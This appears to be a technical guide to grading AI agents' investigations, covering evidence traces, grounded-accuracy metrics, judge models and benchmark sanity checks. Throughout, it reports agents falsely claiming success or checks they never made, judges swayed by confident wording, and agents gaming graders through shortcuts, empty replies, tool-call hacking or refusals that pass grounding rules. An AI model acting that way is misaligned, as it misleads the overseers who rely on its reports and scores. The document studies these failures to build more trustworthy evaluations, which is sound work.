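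The same limit applies to event recall in *LEGION*. A broad query may return an attack event among hundreds of harmless ones, and the event then counts as found even if the agent never picked it out.

### Choosing a source for the trace

The methods differ most in what it costs to add another task and in how their errors spread.

| Source of the trace | Cost | Other valid routes | Typical error |
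|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fault | Each new fault needs its own setup and checks | Well covered if builders search all the stored tool results | The trace omits an effect that the builders didn't foresee |
| Linked alerts (Wu and colleagues) | High for the staged attacks, then low per question | One path, though a right answer passes by any route | The trace omits anything that raised no alert |
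| Inserted attack (Amouyal and colleagues) | High for the simulator and templates, then low per run | Any query can find an event, but only attack events count | Useful background facts get no credit |
| Simulated company with rules (Flynt) | High for the world and its rules, then low per question | Any route within the rules | One bad rule affects every question based on it |
| Human solutions (Liu and colleagues) | About US$63 per task | Several routes, but rare ones may be missing | Reviewers overlook a fact or write a check that is too loose |

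The $63 figure is TAE-Bench's total cost of about $12,000 divided by its 191 tasks. The total covers task design, annotation and evaluation. Even if all of it had gone to the solvers, each complete solution would have cost only $21, so the total may not include the researchers' own time. At $63 each, human traces for the 589 test questions in *ExCyTIn-Bench* would cost about $37,000.

How a tester should check the traces depends on how errors spread. *GroundEval*'s configuration has 25 types of causal link and 19 types of absence, so a person can review all 44 rules in a day or two. Correcting one rule corrects every question that depends on it. Mistakes in human traces are mostly independent. Reviewing all 11,846 facts in TAE-Bench at five minutes each would take nearly 1,000 hours, so a tester can realistically check only a random sample.

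A tester can also combine the methods. Suppose the payment failure were a real incident from a company's archive, with no planted fault. Software could map the connections between services from their dependencies and logs, which would give a first version of E1 and E2. Three engineers could then solve the case independently, and their solutions would probably add E3. The tester would list the settings and measurements that an agent has to check to rule out a full disk or a withdrawn permission. The answer is the weak point, because nobody knows for certain what caused a real incident. If the engineers reach different diagnoses and the records don't show which is right, the tester should leave the case out.

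## Scoring a run against the evidence trace

Once a task has an evidence trace, code can compare each run record with it. The comparison yields several numbers, and a weak investigation can look good on any one of them.

### Four runs of the payment failure

Suppose four agents investigate the payment failure and have the version of `get_status` that also shows whether a database is read-only. Agents A and C find the read-only setting with `get_config`, and D finds it with `get_status`. B gets the database's name by looking up the dependencies of the payment service and then of the order service, and guesses the rest.

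| Run | Evidence observed | Final answer | Correct? | Coverage | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | E1, E2, E3 | `order-db` is read-only | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| B | E1 | `order-db` is read-only | Yes | 0.33 | No |
| C | E1, E2, E3 | The payment service is at fault | No | 1 | Yes |
| D | E1, E2, E3 | `order-db` is read-only | Yes | 1 | Yes |

Three of the four answers are right, so outcome accuracy is 75%. Only A and D have a correct answer and enough evidence for it, so *grounded accuracy* is 50%. *Coverage* is the share of the required evidence that the agent observed, and its mean is

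$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + 1 + 1}{4} \approx 0.83.$$

One of the three correct answers, B's, is an ungrounded success.

The share of runs that reached closure is also 75%, but run B fell short of closure and run C gave the wrong answer. The two averages can't show whether the same run failed both checks. If a share *p* of runs are correct and a share *q* reach closure, grounded accuracy can be anywhere from max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) to min(*p*, *q*), which is 50% to 75% here. A tester therefore has to combine the two results for each run before averaging.

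### What each measure counts and misses

All the evidence measures depend on a rule for when an agent has observed an item. Establishing a fact can take one tool result or several together. Wang and colleagues call each sufficient set of results a bundle, and count a fact as established when the run record contains every result in at least one of its bundles. E3 has two bundles, one for each tool that shows the setting.

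**Coverage.** If *R* is the set of required items and *O* the set that the agent observed before answering, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|O \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

This formula goes wrong when a trace contains alternatives. In the case of the unreachable currency service, an agent could prove the cause with M1 and M4, or with M1, M2 and M3. An agent that observes M1 and M4 has all the evidence it needs, but it has seen only two of the four listed facts and would get 0.5. The remedy is to compare the run with each sufficient set *K* and keep the best result:

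$$\text{coverage} = \max_{K} \frac{|O \cap K|}{|K|}.$$

The agent then scores 1. Even in this form, coverage gives every item equal weight, so B gets a third of the total credit for E1, although no diagnosis follows from E1 alone.

**Closure.** A run reaches closure if *O* contains at least one whole sufficient set. This is the right test of whether the evidence could justify the answer, but an agent that missed one item gets the same result as an agent that observed nothing. Closure also doesn't depend on what the agent concluded, which is why C passes.

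**Order consistency.** Some facts give the agent a reason to look for others. Let *P* be the pairs (*a*, *b*) in which *a* should come before *b* and the agent observed both, and let *t* be the time at which it first observed each item. Then

$$\text{order consistency} = \frac{|\{(a,b) \in P : t_a < t_b\}|}{|P|}.$$

Suppose the trace places E1 before E3. An agent that reads the settings of every database, notices the read-only one and only then connects it to payments would score 0. It has the same evidence as A, so the low score reflects how it searched, not whether its answer is supported. B observed only one item, so it has no pairs and its score is undefined. Recording undefined scores as 1 would reward agents for stopping early.

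**Call precision** is the number of calls that revealed a new evidence item, divided by all calls. A gets 3/3. If A had also checked the disk and the receipts service, it would get 3/5, although ruling out a full disk is good practice. TAE-Bench's labels also credit calls that prepare for a useful one, which makes the measure less strict. An agent can still get a perfect score by making one useful call and then guessing.

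**Node F1 and link F1** compare the agent's final account of the fault with the reference map. *Beyond Fault Localization* uses both scores and calls the second Edge F1. Suppose C reports that trouble began in the payment service and spread to the order service and its database. It has named all the right components, so its node F1 is 1, but both links point the wrong way, so its link F1 is 0. B could draw the correct map from general knowledge of shops and score 1 on both, despite having observed only E1.

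### What a combined score hides

Many testers want one number per run. The obvious choice is a weighted average of the outcome and the coverage,

$$S = w \times \text{outcome} + (1 - w) \times \text{coverage}.$$

Flynt recommends a value of *w* for each of his three types of question: 0.3 for absences, 0.4 for what a person could have known, and 0.5 for causes. With these weights, the four runs score as follows.

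| Weight on the answer | A and D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

At a weight of 0.4, the score doesn't separate B from C, and a small change in the weight puts either one ahead. But B needs to investigate further before it answers, while C needs to interpret what it found. An engineer who reads C's run record can correct the diagnosis, because the record contains the read-only setting. B's answer would get payments working again, but an engineer would find no reason in B's record to trust that answer.

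Flynt publishes the separate scores alongside the total, so readers who look at them avoid the problem. ExCyTIn-Bench's decaying credit is harder to interpret because a single reward covers both right answers and intermediate facts.

### Facts and alternatives, not a sequence of calls

A grader that required A's exact calls would fail D, which found the setting with a different tool. An agent that starts with E1 can collect E2 and E3 in either order and can get E3 with either tool, so there are four valid sequences even without extra calls. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the average case has three facts and about three ways to establish each one, which would give roughly 30 combinations of results, and more if their order counts.

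Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, an early alternative from Apple, graded phone assistants by *milestones*, which are events that must happen at some point in the run. In one scenario, the user wants to send a text message, but the phone's cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show that cellular service is on.
2. The agent has looked up the contact, before or after turning on the service.
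3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right details, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message is in the phone's database.

The grader measures how closely each milestone *v<sub>i</sub>* resembles the state of the phone and conversation *s* at each turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then looks for the matching *f* of milestones to turns that gives the highest average without breaking the required order:

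$$\text{score} = \max_{f} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, s_{f(i)}).$$

An agent that tries to send the message first, gets an error and then turns on the service loses no milestone points, because the benchmark counts turns separately. The benchmark also has *minefields*, events that must not happen, and a run that matches one scores zero. In one scenario, the agent has no way to find out the current time, so any call to calculate how far away a date is must use an invented value. GPT-4 made such a call and scored zero.

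Milestones solve most of the ordering problem, but some still name a tool. An agent that got the phone number by asking the user would miss milestone 2, even though it learned the same fact. An evidence item that listed both ways of learning the number would avoid this.

A test of investigation should use closure to decide whether a run passes, and average coverage to show how close failed runs came. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) follows an earlier protocol that counts a *ToolSandbox* scenario as a success when its score exceeds 0.55. With the same threshold on coverage, an agent that observed E1 and E2 but never saw the read-only setting would pass the payment failure case with a score of 0.67.

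### Rules about the order of events

Sometimes order does matter. An agent with permission to repair the database should see the read-only setting before it changes anything. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. It has operators for "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (W, in a version that doesn't require the awaited event to happen). The rule for the repair agent would be

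$$\neg\,\text{change}\ \mathsf{W}\ \text{E3},$$

meaning that the agent makes no change until it has observed E3. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score is

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

Software can check a rule like this before each call as well as after the run. Elkoussy and Perez tried both on seven models, using synthetic arithmetic tasks with prescribed procedures. Blocking a forbidden call and warning the agent improved compliance for five models. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, because the agents lost the chance to recover.

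Without any blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but had a compliance score of only 0.74, while Qwen3-Next-80B was right in 43.3% of runs and scored 0.87. Their resemblance to B and C could be misleading, because Elkoussy and Perez derived the rules for each task from one reference run, and rules on order and the number of calls carry about 73% of the weight. DeepSeek passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall sequence. Some models sent calls together that the reference run made one at a time, which breaks an order rule even if no call needed another's result. Such rules suit a task that prescribes a procedure. For an investigation, the tester should keep only the order rules that have a clear reason.

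*AgentLTL* also has a grounding rule, which requires every file, function and other identifier in the answer to appear in a file that the agent opened. Elkoussy and Perez tested it on 1,917 runs in which agents had to find where a function or class was defined in one of 16 Python projects. With the ordinary prompt, the largest Qwen model was right about half the time, but none of its correct answers passed. The rule is strict because one ungrounded name fails the whole answer, and a path that the agent saw only in a list of files doesn't count as grounded. An agent can also pass easily by refusing to answer, because a refusal contains no identifiers to check. When the prompt was changed to require either evidence or a refusal, 91.7% of that model's passing runs were refusals.

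A judge model with access to the run record agreed with the grounding rule in 77.6% of runs. That sounds high, but the judge accepted only 6.4% of the answers and the rule accepted 20.9%, so two graders who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree

$$0.064 \times 0.209 + 0.936 \times 0.791 \approx 75.4\%$$

of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.09. The same figures imply that the judge and the rule both accepted only about 2.5% of the runs, so the rule rejected roughly three in five of the answers that the judge accepted. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient, which these numbers don't support.

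They also tried a judge that was given only the question and the answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. It agreed with the answer key in 62.8% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 67.4% with the stricter one. These figures aren't comparable with the 77.6%, because this judge had a different task.

### Observing a fact and using it

C observed everything and still blamed the wrong service, and even A might have chosen its answer before it saw the setting. Testing whether an agent relied on its evidence requires another kind of check.

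For agents that act, the check can tie the evidence to the action. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, introduce SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in which agents decide on or carry out actions such as refunds. For each action *a*, the benchmark lists the facts *R*(*a*) that have to be in place first:

$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{the agent established every } r \in R(a) \text{ before } a.$$

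The facts must be about the right object, so reading the amount of one charge doesn't support a refund of another, even if the two amounts are equal. If the agent then has to give the customer the refund number, it must use the one the refund tool returned.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in two harnesses each. On cases that call for a single action, agents acted before their evidence was complete in between 37.0% and 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action. When they completed the evidence first, they carried out the action correctly at least 93.2% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and harness, and 83.3% of the time in the other. On these tasks, agents stopped investigating early, as B did, much more often than they mishandled complete evidence, as C did. But the cases in which agents collected all the evidence may have been easier, so the figures don't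 prove that more evidence would have fixed the other runs.

The agents found it far easier to judge whether an action was justified than to investigate it. GLM-5.2, running in its own harness, correctly answered 97.7% of the static questions, which only required it to allow, block or defer a proposed action, but it completed just 12.1% of the cases that required a chain of actions.

An action can meet the formula even if the agent ignored the evidence, and Lin and colleagues say they measure observable support, not internal reliance. To test reliance more directly, they made one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the record, though not necessarily before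 acting. A grader that checked only for the right call would have passed nearly all of these runs, so an evidence item has to specify what the result must show.

Contradicting the evidence had a larger effect than removing it. In the 22 cases where the researchers could alter a record to rule out the action, agents acted 55 to 70 points less often. A tester could similarly replay the payment failure with a full disk and `read_only=false`. If the agent still blames the read-only setting, it wasn't using E3.

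For agents that answer questions, *When May an Agent Stop?* (Jason Liu, 2026) puts the check at the point when the agent tries to finish. The agent has to submit a certificate that lists each claim in its answer, the entries in the run record that support it, and the calculation that connects them. A program confirms that the entries exist, that the calls succeeded, that they concern the right object and dates, and that repeating the calculation gives the claimed value. If any of these checks fails, the agent has to continue. B couldn't cite an entry that shows the read-only setting, so it would have to go back and check the setting.

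Liu compared this method with an existing controller that decides when an agent may stop, on small synthetic tasks such as lookups, totals and rankings. In 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the controller let agents stop without support 40 times, and the certificate check never did. Most of the difference came from withholding unsupported answers. Across all 132 runs, including another 66 that began with complete evidence, agents reached a supported answer in 97 runs with certificates and 92 with the controller. The certificates used about 4,650 extra tokens per run.

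The method works best when the answer is a value that a program can recompute. It allows operations such as sums, differences and rankings, so if the diagnosis is that a read-only setting made payments fail, the program could confirm the setting but not that it caused the failures. The method also relies on a list of requirements that someone else wrote, and an agent can finish without E1 if the list omits it. An agent can also guess the answer first and look for something to cite afterward.

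### Unusual but valid work

A trace contains only the routes its writers thought of, so an agent that finds a better one can get a lower process score. Extra calls are the smaller part of this problem because they affect only call precision, not coverage or closure. Fan and colleagues label reasonable but unproductive steps as neutral, and their annotators, working independently, agreed on 89.1% of all step labels. The models they tested had trouble telling neutral steps from errors. A tester should therefore treat an unmatched call as neutral until a person has reviewed it.

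A missing alternative route is a more serious error, because it makes a sound investigation look like a guess. Reviewers should start with the runs that have a correct answer but no closure, since a missing route would affect them most. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, 5 of 100 such runs had used a valid route that the annotators had missed. At the same rate, a benchmark with 1,000 runs, 300 of them correct without closure, would have 15 misjudged runs and a grounded accuracy 1.5 points too low.

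When a reviewer finds a valid route that the trace lacks, the tester should add it, give the trace a new version number and rescore every model's runs. If the tester corrects only the score of the run under review, models whose runs are reviewed more often gain an advantage. Wrong answers with complete evidence are also worth reading, because they may show that the facts listed in the trace fit more than one cause.

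The report should then give the outcome and the evidence side by side, as counts of runs.

| | Closure | No closure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 (A, D) | 1 (B) |
| Wrong answer | 1 (C) | 0 |

Elkoussy and Perez present their grounding results in the same four groups. This layout also limits the harm from a disputed trace. If a reviewer decides that B's evidence was enough after all, B moves one cell to the left and grounded accuracy rises to 75%, but outcome accuracy doesn't change.

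## Using a language model to grade investigations

Testers use judge models to grade free text and to check requirements that have no executable check, such as whether the agent told the user how sure it was. For example, an agent might report that the order service can't save anything "because its database refuses changes". A grader has to decide whether this means the read-only setting, a full disk or neither, which a search for a fixed phrase can't do.

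### When code isn't enough

When code and a judge model can both grade a task, code is usually more accurate. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in desktop programs, compared both methods with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. Coded checks, which read the program's final state, agreed with people on 113 runs. A judge model, which read the agent's reasoning and actions and then looked at selected screenshots, agreed on 95. Some mistakes are hard to see on a screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two.

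The coded checks also had errors. The builders ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and compared the checks' results with a judge model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong in 76 of those. Fixing most of these errors raised the checks' agreement with people from 85% to 94%, so a judge model can help test coded checks even when those checks do the final grading.

The builders also excluded 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. Free-text criteria are harder to drop from a test of investigation, because the agent's explanation is part of what the test measures.

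### What the judge sees

In run B of the payment failure, the agent found the name of the order database and guessed that it was read-only. Suppose its report adds, "I confirmed the setting." Whether a judge can detect the false claim depends on what the tester shows it.

| What the judge sees | What it can learn about run B |
|---|---|
| The answer only | The diagnosis is plausible |
| The answer and the agent's account | The agent claims to have checked the setting |
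| The full run record | No tool call returned the setting |
| Tools to search the record and inspect the system | No tool call returned the setting, but the database is in fact read-only |

A judge that sees only the answer, as in Flynt's test, has little to go on except how the answer reads.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured the effect of confident wording on customer-service runs from tau2-bench. In 616 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success. Five judge models tried to distinguish a sample of these from real successes. The best result was an AUROC of 0.65, meaning the judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" got completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the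 task. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), two judge models overestimated a confident-sounding agent's success rate by about 20 and 23 percentage points.

No judge scored above 0.65, even when Advani removed the agent's confident closing message, removed all of the agent's text, or gave the judge the benchmark's full task specification. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. The test was also harder than spotting failures in general, because Advani used confident wording to identify the false successes.

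This bias can distort comparisons between agents as well as individual scores. If two agents investigate equally well but one writes more confident reports, a judge that can't check the reports may rank that agent higher.

### Crediting nothing without evidence

A tester can reduce the bias by requiring the agent to support its conclusion with evidence. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo et al., 2026) does this for security incidents in cloud systems. The agent gets an alert and has to decide whether it reflects a real attack. If the alert is about stolen credentials, the agent can write a convincing report just by rewording it, which the researchers call *alert parroting*. An investigation would add facts that the alert doesn't contain, such as which accounts the intruder entered and which files they took.

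The benchmark's 794 cases (475 attacks and 319 false alarms) come from 129 incident patterns in the records of Amazon Web Services, where the researchers work. They replayed the patterns in test accounts. A language model proposed variations, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them. For each case, engineers listed the expected findings and marked a finding as *novel* if it wasn't in the alert and required a tool to discover.

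The judge model assumes by default that no attack took place and accepts a claim of an attack only if the investigation provides concrete evidence. Under a similar rule for the payment failure, an agent would earn credit for a quoted log line and the setting, but not for merely stating that "the order database is at fault." The rule is a weaker test of how an agent handles false alarms, because an agent that dismisses an alert without investigating already agrees with the default assumption. Begimher and colleagues don't report how often the judge rejected a decision for lack of evidence.

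They didn't use the judge to count findings, because in early trials people often disagreed with its matches. They used ROUGE-L instead, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order. In its common form, the score for texts of *m* and *n* words is

$$\frac{2 \times L}{m + n},$$

where *L* is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, with gaps allowed. A score above 0.42 counted as a match. They chose this threshold because it agreed best with human labels, at 91.3%, so agreement on new reports may be lower.

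Such a rule always gives the same result, but the result can be wrong. Suppose the expected finding is "order-db is read-only", which is five words if hyphens separate words. The false statement "order-db is not read-only" scores 10/11, or 0.91, and passes, while the correct paraphrase "The database refuses every change" scores 0.

The builders tested only their own agent, so we can't tell whether the benchmark separates good investigators from poor ones. The agent recognized 97.1% of the attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. In the attack cases it reported an average of 5.67 novel findings, or 41.9% of those expected, so it was much better at reaching the right decision than at finding the supporting facts.

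The figures for depth are also inconsistent. The agent reportedly made at least five novel findings in 68.4% of attack cases but at least three in only 64.6%, which is impossible. Weighting the results for the four types of attack by number of cases gives about 45% for five or more findings, and about 34% for the share of novel findings reported. Coverage was lowest, at 18.0%, for attacks that run malicious files. Begimher and colleagues attribute this to logs that don't record activity inside a machine. If so, the agent may have been unable to obtain some of the expected findings.

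### Gathering evidence before each verdict

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a grader that has to investigate the run itself. It works in five steps.

1. A small model groups the criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short overview of the run, which doesn't count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator model searches the run record and the final state of the system. Each query returns a limited amount of text.
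3. The investigator proposes claims, each with the exact place that supports it.
4. Software retrieves that source. Code checks simple claims, such as whether a stored value equals $20,000. Other claims go to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the source.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict for each criterion. Sauron accepts it only if the verified claims support it, and lists those claims in a receipt.

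In one example, an agent had to update a household spending report. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, while the bank data the agent had retrieved gave $1,832.48. A grader that read only the report would have had no evidence that the figure was wrong. Sauron compared the two figures and marked the criterion as unmet.

The main test used 100 runs of a personal assistant, with 2,586 criteria. Two people graded each criterion independently, and a third settled disagreements. 411 criteria concerned the process, such as whether the agent consulted an account before reporting a total, and 2,175 concerned the outcome. Every grader used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the table gives F1 scores for finding unmet criteria. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, so a grader that marked everything as unmet would score about 0.46 overall.

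| Grader | What it can inspect besides the agent's answer | Process | Outcome | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Run record and final state | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Run record and final state | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

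Sauron had the best overall score with all eight models tested. On average, it beat Gandalf by seven points on process criteria and one point on outcomes, so reading the run record helped most with judging process, which a test of investigation needs to do. Agent-as-a-Judge had access to the same two sources as Sauron but did much worse, so access alone wasn't enough.

Gandalf did well on process criteria without the run record partly because some actions leave traces in the final state. It may also have relied on the agent's answer, which works only if agents report honestly. To test this, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean copy and one with a planted fault, such as a deleted tool call or a claim about an action the agent never took. Sauron gave the right verdict on 97% of the faulty copies and the wrong one on 2% of the clean copies. Gandalf, when also given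 the full run record, was right on 74% of the faulty copies and wrong on 7% of the clean ones.

Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15 without access to the run record, but by only 0.03 without the checks on individual claims. Leaving out those checks also cut the cost by 40%, so a tester on a small budget could drop them before giving up access to the record.

The results come from favorable conditions. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built both the grader and the assistant tests, and a single agent model produced all the runs. The researchers also tested Sauron on TRAIL, an outside collection of real runs in which people had marked the errors. Sauron correctly identified both the type and location of an average of 44% of the errors in research tasks and 10% in software tasks. It still beat the other graders, but looking for any of 21 kinds of error is much harder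 than checking a specific requirement. An evidence trace helps by specifying which facts the judge should look for.

On the assistant runs, Sauron's grades differed from the final human labels on 65 criteria, or 2.5%. The two people had disagreed with each other on 5%. In 48 of the 65 cases, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the people had. One criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron failed a report that gave only "May 22". For such cases, clearer criteria would help more than a better model.

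Collecting evidence first can also help a simpler judge. Nam and colleagues had a judge model list what was visible in a web agent's screenshots before deciding whether they supported the answer. It agreed with people on 89% to 97% of runs, depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when the same model worked directly from the screenshots. The method fails when the list is incomplete. In one case, the judge left out details in a product photo that supported the agent's answer.

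### Reading the environment in place of the agent's account

A judge can also inspect the state of the environment after the agent finishes. In one *VeriCUA* (2026) case, an agent was asked to record one video but recorded three clips and claimed to be done. Two judges passed the run, but a third, which read the phone's media store, found the extra clips.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this approach on harmful actions, such as copying private files. It compared three judges built on the same model. The first read the agent's tool calls and final message. The second used tools to read the environment and saw nothing the agent had written about its work. The third had both sources. On OS-Harm, a set of 150 recorded desktop runs, the environment consisted of recorded screens and the original files. On the other two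 test sets, it was the system as the agent had left it. The table shows the share of confirmed harms that each judge caught, and the share that at least one of the first two caught.

| Test set | Record | Environment | Either of these judges | One judge with both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files (44 harms) | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser (22 harms) | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm (61 harms) | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

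The environment judge did worst on OS-Harm, where an agent sometimes followed a malicious instruction without changing anything. It also raised false alarms on 14 of the 86 harmless runs there, compared with 6 for the judge that read the record.

On the same OS-Harm runs, the combined judge, which also had an account of what happened, made about half as many tool calls as the environment judge (an average of 12.6 versus 24.1). Across the three test sets, the combined judge missed 25 harms and the environment judge missed 28, according to the tables from Setia and colleagues, although they conclude that the combined judge missed more. Their results better support keeping two separate verdicts. Together, the separate judges caught 109 of the 127 harms, compared with 102 for the combined judge, and raised only one more false alarm on OS-Harm.

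The environment judge could also abstain, and did so on 26 of 75 browser runs, none of which contained a confirmed harm. Disagreement between the two judges is another useful warning, but they can also agree on a wrong verdict. On OS-Harm, they agreed on 84% of runs, and 15% of those shared verdicts were wrong.

This method doesn't transfer directly to the payment failure. The agent's tools only read data, so the database looks the same whether or not the agent checked it. A judge that saw only the environment could confirm the diagnosis but couldn't tell how the agent had reached it. The closest equivalent is to show the judge the tool calls and their results but withhold the agent's reasoning and summary.

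### A grading procedure

For the payment failure, a tester could combine these methods as follows.

1. Code checks whether the run record shows E1, E2 and E3.
2. The judge gets the tool calls, the exact results and the diagnosis, without the agent's reasoning or summary. It decides only what code can't, such as whether "its database refuses changes" names the right cause.
3. For every verdict, the judge cites an entry in the run record, and software confirms that the entry exists and contains the cited text.
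4. The judge may answer "insufficient evidence".
5. The judge then gets the agent's account and lists any claims that the record doesn't support. The tester keeps both sets of verdicts.

In the fourth step, the verdict on E3 is "not met" if the record is complete and no result shows the read-only setting, and "insufficient evidence" if the record is cut off or missing a result. Sauron has no "insufficient evidence" verdict. It marks an undecided criterion as unmet and notes that evidence is missing, so a tester who counts only the verdicts would blame the agent for gaps in the record. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a grader that lists what remains unresolved alongside its verdict, in a form that others can inspect and replay.

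If the judge can query the system, the tester needs to log those queries separately, as in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). Otherwise the judge's lookup of the read-only setting could count as the agent's.

People should then grade a random sample of the same criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's verdicts by hand and confirmed 89.3%, which has a margin of error of about five points. One agreement figure isn't enough, because missed failures and false alarms affect the score differently. Suppose 40% of runs lack support for their answers, and the judge catches 74% of these and wrongly flags 7% of the others, as Gandalf did in the test with planted faults. It will report a rate of

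$$0.4 \times 0.74 + 0.6 \times 0.07 \approx 34\%.$$

The tester should measure both error rates separately for each agent, since a judge influenced by confident writing may misgrade some agents more often than others.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron costs about $3 per run, or roughly 12 cents per criterion, and its overall F1 is 0.96. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it costs about 8 cents per run and its F1 falls to 0.91. Autorubric, which reads only the answer, scored 0.65 with Sol at 76 cents per run. For this kind of grading, access to the evidence improved F1 more than a stronger model did.

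Even a judge that cites its evidence can be misled by text the agent wrote, such as a note in a file that falsely reports a completed check. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge this risk and haven't tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it. A tester can avoid the problem for E1, E2 and E3 by having code accept only tool results that the harness recorded.

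## Testing the evaluation before relying on it

A benchmark with a truncated log or a faulty evidence check still produces scores that look normal. A tester can find many of these faults with a few tests before comparing any models.

### Five tests, in order

| Test | Expected result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay a reference solution through the agent's own tools | Correct answer and evidence closure | An item is out of reach, or its check is broken |
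| 2. Run a model without tools | Accuracy close to guessing | The complaint gives away the answer, or the model already knows the case |
| 3. Serve another case's data | The answer follows the new data | The answer comes from the complaint, memory or a leak |
| 4. Remove the decisive item | Accuracy falls | The same fact is available elsewhere, or agents guess it |
| 5. Have people review credited and uncredited calls | Reviewers agree with the checks | A check is too loose, or the trace lacks a valid route |

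The order matters. If an item was out of reach from the start, for example, removing it in the fourth test changes nothing.

**Replaying a solution.** The script that checks whether the tools are sufficient can also submit the right answer and have the grader score its run record. For the payment failure, a truncated log would show up as a missing E2 before any agent lost marks for it. The tester should also replay the solution with one call left out and confirm that the grader reports no closure.

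The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends an automatic solver for the same purpose. Trial runs can also show that a task is too easy. When Zhu and colleagues tested CVE-Bench, a benchmark on attacking vulnerable websites, agents passed one check every time. The check was meant to confirm that the website had contacted a forbidden server, but agents could pass it by contacting the server directly. Preventing this lowered their success rates by 10%.

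**Running without tools.** Suppose a model diagnoses 20 of 100 cases correctly without tools and 70 with them. The 95% margin on the second figure is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.09,$$

or 9 percentage points, so the range is about 61% to 79%. The margin on the first figure is about 8 points. The gap of 50 points is far too large to be chance, so the tools clearly helped.

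The result doesn't show how many of the 70 correct answers had enough evidence behind them. An agent might have used the tools to find the rejected writes and then guessed the cause. The tester also can't subtract the 20 cases as guesses, because the agent may have investigated them properly when it had tools. Grounded accuracy could be anything from 0% to 70%, and the tester can narrow that range only by checking the evidence trace.

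Even when an agent has tools, some of its correct answers can come from elsewhere. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that query a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. One existing agent, PoG, correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in the GTSQA test set, but its queries returned the right answer for only 35.7% of the questions. At least 9% of its correct answers therefore did not come from its queries.

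It also helps to run an agent that does nothing. In the airline part of τ-bench, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and on those tasks the grader passes an agent that leaves the records unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent returning empty replies would score 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

**Serving another case's data.** Replaying the payment failure with a full disk can show whether an agent relied on E3, and it also tests the benchmark. If only one agent still blames read-only mode, the problem is probably that agent, but if every agent does, the benchmark is more likely to be leaking the original answer, perhaps through the wording of the complaint. The two cases should share a complaint and component names, because an agent could otherwise notice the mismatch.

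In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the agent's version of this problem *tool-call hacking*. The agent makes the calls its training rewarded, but its answer doesn't depend on the results. They say the symptom is that the reasoning or the answer stays the same when the results change in meaningful ways.

**Removing the decisive item.** The tester deletes the read-only setting from `get_config`, along with any status message or log line that reveals it. The disk measurements still rule out a full disk, which leaves read-only mode and a withdrawn permission. If those two faults are equally common, accuracy on such cases should fall to about 50%. If it stays at 90%, either agents can still find the setting in a way the tester overlooked, or the read-only fault is so common that they can guess it.

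To choose which item to remove, a tester can use the *evidence cut-set* proposed by Kwok and colleagues. This is the smallest set of observations that distinguishes the true cause from every decoy, so removing any member leaves at least one wrong cause possible.

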